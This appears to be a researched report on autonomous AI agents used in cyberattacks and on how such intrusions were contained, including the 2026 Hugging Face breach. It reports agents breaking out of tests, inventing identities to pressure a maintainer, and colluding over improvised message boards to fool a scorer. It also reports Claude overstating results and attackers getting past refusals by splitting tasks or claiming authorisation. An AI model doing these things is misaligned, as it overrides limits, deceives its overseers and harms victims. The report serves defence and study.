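# Containing misuse of autonomous AI agents and keeping defences effective as models improve

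## What misuse of autonomous agents is, and who can stop it

An autonomous agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Misuse means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Criminals and state-backed hackers now give agents a target and leave much of the attack to them. In December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were automating attacks in this way on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026). Stopping such an attack usually takes several parties, because the model, the machines the agent runs on and the systems it breaks into tend to belong to different people.

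### How an agent carries out an attack

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness also carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. In joint guidance on "agentic AI", ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand similarly describe a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. They add that some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task.

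Harnesses built for hacking are easy to find. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, the security writer Miessler (2026) counted 154 open-source ones in November. Attackers from 26 groups had used 14 of them in real attacks.

That same month, Google's threat researchers disclosed an attack by Russian-speaking hackers using an AI system named exploit_agent, as Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The system built and ran an attack on credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system) in under six hours and took thousands of logins with almost no human help, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). It was an agent because it combined a model with a framework, the harness, and using it to steal logins was misuse. Containment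 means stopping an incident from spreading or continuing, before anyone repairs the damage. Here, that would mean shutting the agent out of every system it could still reach and making the stolen logins useless.

Whether "first" is accurate in that headline depends on how one defines the category. Forlini reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026) that in the Cairn campaign, which began in September, one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies for roughly $5,000, and that the hacker had nothing more to do after starting them.

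Agents change the speed of an attack and the skill it requires. Microsoft described an AI-assisted intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but left serious flaws in his own work. Google's researchers saw a similar weakness in exploit_agent, which Otto describes as sacrificing stealth for speed and leaving conspicuous traces. Defenders may therefore have plenty of evidence, if somebody examines it during the attack.

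### When nobody intended the attack

An agent can also break into real systems without anybody wanting it to. Unsanctioned agent behaviour is harmful action that nobody told the agent to take. Several cases came to light in 2026, mostly from tests of how well models can hack.

One of the fullest accounts is the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It gave them open internet access and switched off the providers' classifiers, the separate models that read requests or answers and block harmful ones. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities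 to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

A few days before AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These cases are closer to ordinary instruction-following, because the prompts had told the models to break into a target. The prompts had also said that everything around the models was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were nearer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is a company's judgement of its own product, and the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 counts against it. In all four runs against one company, the model eventually recognised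 that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

To the victim, such an intrusion looks like a crime. Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, which are the openings a criminal would try. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intruder in July 2026 but at first could say only that it was an autonomous agent, not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In October, agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents came from an outside company's evaluation and reached no private data.

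The first steps are the same for both kinds of incident, so a victim does best to treat an unknown agent as hostile and find out who operated it afterwards. The operator's identity matters later, because a testing organisation can end its runs, hand over its logs and help clean up, whereas a criminal has good reason to come back.

Accidents in testing are also useful to responders because the operator, unlike criminals, has a full record of what the agent did and an interest in publishing it. But both AISI and Anthropic ran the models without the usual safeguards (the measures in a model or its service that prevent misuse), and AISI cautions that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a publicly sold model would do the same unprompted. They are better evidence of what an attacker could do with a model whose safeguards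 had been removed, and of what ordinary organisations fail to notice.

A third situation mixes the two. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an attacker can hijack an organisation's own agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. This is misuse, although the agent's owner meant no harm. It is hard to spot because the agent acts under a trusted identity and the logs look legitimate. To contain it, the organisation has to withdraw its own agent's permissions.

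### Who can intervene

No single party controls every part of an attack. The table sets out what each can do.

| Party | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: the company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access | Ban accounts; filter requests and answers; alert victims it can identify | It sees only its own service, and has no hold over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
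| Host of the attacker's servers, accounts or files | Take them down | The attacker can rent others, and stolen credentials keep working |
| Victim | Isolate machines, cut off access, change credentials | It has to notice first, and cannot touch the attacker's own machines |
| Maintainer of the software under attack | Refuse malicious code; repair the flaw with a patch | A patch protects only those who install it |
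| State | Warn likely targets, investigate, prosecute | Neither a warning nor a trial halts an attack in progress |

One of Anthropic's three incidents shows how these powers depend on each other. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it quickly, after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and by then Claude had taken the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Removing the package could not end that access. Only the company could cancel the credentials, and it first had to know they had been taken.

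The model's provider has the best view across many victims. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a service provider that can compare events across its customers may detect an attack sooner than any one of them, and may use what it learns from one to protect the rest. The same is true of a company that sells access to a model and can see what its users ask for. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked everything the models did in its three incidents. If so, the provider could have prevented those incidents, but only because the attacks ran on its own service.

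In the public record so far, governments have mostly received reports and issued warnings. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face told law enforcement about its intrusion while the source was still unknown. The source turned out to be a test by an American company.

### The order of incident response

Security teams respond to an incident in a standard order: they detect it, contain it, remove the attacker's footholds, recover, and learn from what happened. The AISI case can illustrate these steps, though AISI operated the agent and was not its victim.

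Detection begins with separating events from incidents. Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable on a system, and an incident as something that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the law or security rules. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged an event in which data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's activity, found the malicious code on a real project, and declared an incident.

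To contain the incident, AISI stopped all the related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models, all within an hour of the alert. A company attacked from outside cannot stop the agent's run, so it disconnects machines and blocks accounts instead. NIST's guide lists changing passwords under recovery, but if an agent is already using stolen credentials, it makes sense to cancel them immediately.

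Eradication means removing every foothold the attacker has left, so that they cannot regain access. This includes deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and closing the flaws that let the attacker in. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for affected systems can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching. With agents, the search has to extend beyond the victim's network. One of AISI's agents had left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, with directions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agent had left.

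Recovery means returning to normal operation from clean backups or rebuilt systems, after checking that the backups are sound. The last step is to find the cause of the incident and change what allowed it to happen. AISI decided to restrict internet access in its exercises and to build monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, showed these steps as a cycle that a specialist team completed once per incident, usually within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because recovery now often takes weeks or months. They want lessons shared as soon as anyone learns them, and they treat preparation as part of running an organisation rather than part of the response.

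The order leaves open the hard choice of when to cut an intruder off. Watching it for a while yields evidence about its methods and reach, whereas cutting it off at once limits the damage. Nelson and colleagues call deliberate delay dangerous because the attacker may gain further access in the meantime, and an intruder that takes three servers in 13 minutes leaves very little time to watch. Their guide only suggests that organisations consider letting security tools isolate a machine without waiting for a person. Against an agent that fast, a response that begins with a telephone call may come too late.

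Even so, detection was the slow step in both sets of test incidents. AISI's agents had been active since 25 July, but the alarm came three days later. They were contained within an hour of it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look.

### How many attacks there have been

The most detailed public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which Miessler built to find out how much attackers use AI. It covers January 2023 to 17 November 2026 and lists 289 reported attacks.

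| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining 197 cases, AI only assisted a person. Many of the early ones are frauds that used a cloned voice or a faked video call, which most people wouldn't call hacking. Of the 92 cases in which the AI carried out attack work itself, the ledger classes 25 as run by the AI on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous.

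Each entry carries a grade for the evidence that AI was involved. "Confirmed" (146 entries) requires a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as account records or recovered prompts. "Strong" (110) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. "Suspected" (33) covers thin or second-hand evidence and attackers' own boasts. The grade covers only the use of AI, so a confirmed entry may be an attack that failed. A second party may not have checked the claim either, since 201 of the 289 entries rest on a single independent publisher. For 170 of them, nobody has publicly named the model, so it is impossible to say whether a provider could have stepped in.

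As *AI Hacking Incidents* warns, these are counts of published reports. An attack is counted only if somebody noticed it, recognised AI's role and wrote it up. The victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the attack. A provider can recognise misuse in its own records, but nobody holds such records for a model that an attacker runs privately, so attacks using those models are probably under-represented. The entries also vary in scale, because each operation counts once whether it hit one firm or a hundred. Companies and journalists also look harder for AI in attacks than they did in 2024, which would raise the total even if attackers had changed nothing.

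A general increase in reporting would raise the counts of assisted and autonomous cases alike, so it would not alone explain why the autonomous share rose from nothing to 45 per cent in two years. Part of the rise may still come from particular interest in stories about AI acting on its own. But Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that autonomous attacks are growing mainly because models have become better at coding and at operating other software. There is good evidence that the autonomous share is rising, but the rate of increase is uncertain.

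Official figures are still much smaller. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November 2026. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These five cases can't show how often such attacks succeed, because investigators are much more likely to look into a break-in than a failed attempt.

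## How AI providers find and cut off attackers' accounts

A provider can see failed attacks as well as successful ones, because its records include what an attacker asked the model to do and what the model did next. Attackers are hard to pick out, however, because ordinary customers use the same models in much the same way, and some of those customers are security testers who break into computers with the owners' permission.

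### From a signal to a ban

A case begins with a signal that something is wrong. Many signals come from classifiers and other automated checks that flag particular requests or answers. Others come from patterns of use. For example, an account that keeps sending several commands a second must be automated, because nobody types that fast. This doesn't prove misuse, since companies run harmless agents at the same speed. Signals can also come from outside the provider. A tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026.

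People on Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team then read the account's activity, look for other accounts run by the same group, and work out who the group is attacking. The company bans the accounts, warns victims and authorities when it considers that appropriate, and uses the case to improve its automated checks. An immediate ban stops that account's attacks, but it alerts the attackers before the team has found their other accounts.

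### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected its best-known case in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

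The attackers' harness divided each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. This deception worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it. Checking requests one at a time is unlikely to catch this method, because the evidence is in how the requests fit together.

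Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but has not published the calculation. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, breaking in through it and exploring the systems behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what data to take, so Claude's share of the work gives little indication of who was in control.

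Claude also overstated its results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is probably a smaller one now. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals whose systems automatically test each stolen credential before using or selling it. Trying to log in shows whether a password works, so software can catch this kind of exaggeration without a person's help.

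The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and used Claude to sort through the data. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier. Ten days is quick for an investigation of some 30 targets, but an agent can get from a first scan to a break-in within hours.

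The bans also did not remove any access the group already had to victims' systems. In one database theft, the agent had created a hidden user account to get back in later, and there were signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access on to other teams. Only the victims could cut off that access, so warning them mattered as much as banning the accounts. Anthropic has not disclosed how many organisations it warned or how quickly, so this part of its response is hard to judge.

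Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, told the same outlet that the attackers had invented nothing new. Anthropic largely concedes this, describing the toolkit as mostly standard open-source software, but it bases its claim to novelty on how much of the work the agent did.

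In the captured logs of a much less skilled attacker, described below, Claude does most of a hacker's work in response to vague prompts, which makes Tentler's objection look weaker. But those logs can't confirm Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002, and outsiders still have little to check those figures against. Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for the link to China and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could have searched for in their own systems. It has since shared more, and its September 2026 report lists addresses and domains for several groups.

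### What the holders of 832 banned accounts did

A single campaign gives little idea of what attackers usually ask for. In Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

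Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger set it had banned because it knew their activity in enough detail to classify, so they are not a random sample. The study also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and it counts each account as one actor, although a single attacker may hold several. It can show what a large group of known attackers did with Claude, but not how common misuse is.

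Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 (67 per cent) worked on malicious software, and 65 per cent tried to disguise their code or files. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Four in five accounts misused Claude Code, so the use of an agent did little to distinguish the most dangerous accounts from the rest.

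Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added these ratings because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing, for example when someone had built working malware but had not yet attacked anybody. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

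Between the first and second half of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Better detection may explain part of this, according to the study, and the score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, which were changing. The mix of techniques is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the score. Looking up the accounts on a system became 8.9 per cent more frequent and automated data theft 6.2 per cent, while the development of attack tools fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. These shifts are modest, but together they suggest a move towards work inside networks that attackers have already entered. They are stronger evidence that behaviour changed than that it changed as much as the rise in riskier accounts implies.

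For detection, the most useful result is that an attacker's technical skill and the number of techniques an account used were both only weakly related to the risk score. GTG-1002 scored the full 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in having a harness that linked its techniques into one continuous operation. Anthropic is therefore developing signals for long chains of autonomous action. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for such behaviour, so companies have no common label for it when they compare cases.

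### Why attackers come back after a ban

A banned attacker's simplest response is to open another account. The propagandists in Anthropic's September 2026 report rotated between accounts and hid behind foreign phone numbers, VPNs and outside services that masked their internet addresses. Other people buy access from unofficial resellers, some of whom use up the allowance on one stolen account after another. These buyers may never have their own account for the provider to ban.

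The novice who breached 14 companies used a Claude installation stolen from a software developer, so Anthropic could have mistaken him for an existing customer with months of harmless work behind him. He ran his agents on a server he had broken into, and its owner noticed, copied his working files and passed them on. This gave OALABS, a security research group, more than 1,000 of his agent sessions. The files also contained the Claude installation, which the developer had used to build websites. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces how an intruder got into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it two weeks later.

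His files also contained several more stolen Claude installations, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), so losing one would have made little difference to him. He also carelessly asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name and location. The logs do not show whether he made money from the data.

His prompts usually presented the work as an authorised security test. Across all the sessions, safeguards blocked Claude nine times and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, after he had already broken in. He generally got past them by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. OALABS notes that he was using older models, so these numbers don't describe the safeguards on current ones. Even so, nine blocks on one account, together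 with a sudden change from web design to scanning other companies' systems, would have given an investigator good reason to look into it.

OALABS still opposes stricter refusals. Its researchers triggered several blocks themselves while building a tool to read the attacker's logs, and they doubt that even people can reliably tell an authorised test from a crime by the requests alone. Help Net Security adds that attackers could move to less restrictive models. These are good reasons to check who the customer is as well as what the request looks like, and Anthropic now sends some sensitive security work through a programme for verified defenders. But a genuine record as a tester does not rule out crime. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected official rewards for reporting flaws from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

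Identity checks are also of limited use when the identity is stolen. Many customers reach a model through an API key, a credential that lets their software use the model at their expense. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to attack political parties, media and related organisations in Europe for a month. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with their owners' traffic, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic reported both cases, and says that the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not breach its own systems.

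The owner of a stolen key may be slow to notice. Hackers stole keys from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and ran up a $600,000 bill for weeks before it noticed, as ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* recounts. METR didn't pay for its own usage, so it had no spending limit to hit, and its tests often produced strange errors that would have looked abnormal for most customers.

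Malware on a customer's computer can capture a session that is already logged in, which gives the attacker the account without a key or password (see eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026)). Anthropic responded to such thefts by revoking access, removing payment methods and refunding users, according to OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026). This locks the attacker out at first, but some malware keeps running and sends the attacker each new session, so the customer also has to remove the malware.

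Attackers can also divide their work between providers. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has collected logs that attackers accidentally left exposed on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which come from four different companies. Forlini reports that the Cairn campaign, which breached about 100 companies, combined Claude Code with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each provider sees only part of the work, which may look harmless, and an attacker banned by one can keep using the other.

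### The attack on OpenCode's users

Cutting off stolen access can require several providers to act together, as an attack in October 2026 showed. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many companies' models. Its online service, Console, stores a team's API keys so that members can share access without seeing them. On the night of 16 October, attackers got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down and may have obtained the keys of 1.4 per cent of Console users, according to Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Forlini says it was 1.4 per cent of all OpenCode users, which would be a much larger number, because the company claimed about 13 million monthly users in July.

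Somebody then used the keys, and users reported unexpected charges of hundreds of dollars. Forlini cites losses of up to $1,700. 杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*, reports that some people received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before they heard from OpenCode about the breach.

OpenCode emailed the affected users the next day and notified all three providers. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys that they believed the attackers had, while OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund them, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026). Banning these accounts, unlike banning an attacker's own, would punish the victims, so it is better to cancel the key and keep the customer's account open. Suspending a single project can still harm a victim. One user said that Google had suspended his project for excessive abuse, and that he also had a bill of about €200.

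Users also had to act. Poireault relays advice from the security firm Safeguard to replace every key that might have leaked, including those with no suspicious charges, because a thief may not have used them yet. Safeguard also advised users to test afterwards that the old keys no longer worked.

Cancelling keys did not protect OpenCode's own servers. Its co-founder Dax Raad wrote on 18 October that an autonomous model had been attacking them without pause for 48 hours, and the team had to keep its own defensive agents running day and night. The attackers' purpose is unclear. OpenCode called the breach part of a "distillation attack", meaning an attempt to collect a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Sceptics regard it as ordinary theft and point out that nobody has shown the attackers used the keys for distillation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4%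 of Console Users* (2026). Knowing the purpose would help providers, because bulk collection leaves a different pattern of use from hacking or resale.

### What providers could share, and what privacy rules out

OpenCode's warning let each of the three companies act on keys that it might not have recognised as stolen. A similar warning could have helped against the criminals in Anthropic's September report who took several providers' keys from one AI company and then attacked about 30 others in four days. If someone had warned those providers quickly, they could have revoked all the stolen keys at once.

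Sharing information could also help providers detect attackers who divide their work across several providers. If two providers each see odd but inconclusive activity from the same server at the same hour, their combined evidence may justify an investigation that neither would have opened alone. A provider that bans an attacker could pass on the server addresses and domains involved, so that others can check whether the attacker has moved to them. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic already shares technical traces, techniques and findings with partners in government and industry. They don't name the partners or give any measure of how quickly Anthropic shares this information, and a slow warning may arrive after the attacker has stopped using the same server.

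Privacy becomes a serious limit once providers go beyond such traces and share what customers wrote. An account's history may include material unrelated to the crime. The novice's copy of Claude held months of an innocent developer's projects, which a provider would have exposed by passing on the full history. The history may also include what the attacker stole. The French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, which European law protects especially strictly, and sending a transcript of that theft to five companies would give all five a copy of that information.

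The EU's General Data Protection Regulation accepts network security as a legitimate reason to handle personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. A stolen key, a malicious domain or a description of an attacker's harness fits within that limit much more easily than a conversation does. Customers' names and payment details fall somewhere in between. They would be the most useful way to recognise a banned person who opens an account elsewhere, but mistakes in them would also do the most damage.

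If providers automatically copied one another's bans, they would probably ban some people by mistake, because security researchers set off the same alarms as criminals. The OALABS researchers, for example, might have lost access to every major model for studying an attack. A company that receives a shared name should therefore check its own records before it bans anyone. Attackers can use that delay, but providers can cancel a stolen key immediately because they can give its rightful owner a new one.

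## How an intrusion by agents was contained: Hugging Face, July 2026

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and gained deep access to its live systems. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI was evaluating with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They left their test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to find information that might help them pass. Nobody had told them to do this, so it was unsanctioned agent behaviour rather than misuse.

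No other attack run by agents has such a full public record of how people stopped it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after cutting the agents off, and a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, published their findings from OpenAI's own records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

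Hugging Face did not learn whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended. Before then, it responded as it would have to a criminal, so its account is also useful evidence about misuse.

### The timeline from both sides

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. By 26 May some reach the internet, and an internal team notices | Agents create files on the site with customers' leaked login tokens, in work that OpenAI has not linked to the July attack |
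| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the shared service. They rebuild it and close the flaws they know of | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests restart | |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack from inside the tests, and OpenAI does not notice | Agents get into live systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July |
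| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel credentials that its agents had taken | Hugging Face replies that it has already cancelled two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |
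| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that led the attack | |

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations almost by accident. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face only to have the credentials cancelled. OpenAI learned from the reply that it had caused the breach, as Willison (2026) reconstructs in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

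Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Its 16 July disclosure included neither, nor any other technical trace that a reader could have searched for. If Hugging Face had those two names by then, sharing them might have revealed the link up to four days earlier.

### How many agents attacked, and what they took

Hugging Face's first disclosure described one autonomous agent framework working through a swarm of temporary machines. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no number, but *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the figure was accurate. The counts are still approximate, because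 the three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Most of the trouble began with tasks that could not be done. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents had come to steal the solutions, but the transcripts suggest that they broke in mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

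The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator control over part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets connected with hacking tests, according to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. They could also have changed the company's source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its review (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*).

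A criminal with the same access could have done far more harm. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage stayed small largely because the agents had limited aims, so it is weak evidence that the defences they got past were effective.

Hugging Face also had some luck, because the attack had lost much of its force before the company ended it. Noze counted 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator they had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, but they don't know why. The case therefore can't show that Hugging Face would have stopped the attack at full strength. The remaining agents were still dangerous, and copied source code in the early hours of 13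 July.

### What each delay cost

OpenAI had its first warning on about 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The next recorded alert came a month later. During that month, OpenAI was training the model that would later lead the attack, in an environment where agents could do both. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for using improvised channels to cooperate. Because of the delay, the model had probably learned this behaviour.

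The alert of 27 June came 14 days before agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service both to exchange messages and to move through the network, but decided that the run could continue. OpenAI has not explained the decision, but scanning a network may not have looked alarming in a hacking test. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept it for eight more days, until their own activity crashed it. Of all the missed chances to stop the agents, this one would have been the least disruptive to take, because stopping one test would have wasted only some computing time.

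OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were cooperating, although on-call staff had seen the message board a week earlier. The tests restarted on 7 July with the same kind of model. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they had a new message board.

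At Hugging Face, nearly 58 hours passed between the first leak of internal data, early on Saturday 11 July, and the last action in the logs, on Monday afternoon. The agents took less than 13 of those hours to go from running code on one server to controlling several server clusters. According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents access to several clusters at once because somebody had mistakenly given it administrator rights. By Monday the agents also held credentials for the company's private network, code and internal messaging.

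For the next seven days, nobody knew who was responsible. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack without the operator's records and assume that the intruder might return. OpenAI didn't know it had anything to stop, and its agents remained free to attack OpenAI's own systems.

The shortest delay was among the most damaging to OpenAI itself. On 19 July its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine outside their container and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool.

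Shutting down the models took another ten days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the model family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version that somebody was still using lightly. OpenAI describes no further break-ins in that period, but the delay shows that a company can lose track of which copies of its own dangerous model are running.

### Finding the attack and reading its logs with AI

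Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in the alerts from its security tools. The company credits this system with detecting the attack by connecting signals that meant little individually. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests Monday, the day it cut off the agents' access.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion late. According to noze, several of its tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but nobody connected them because the system did not raise their priority as it should have. AI-assisted detection did help Hugging Face find the intruder itself, which two of the victims in Anthropic's test incidents never did, but it was too slow to stop the agents from operating over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff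 within minutes on any day of the week.

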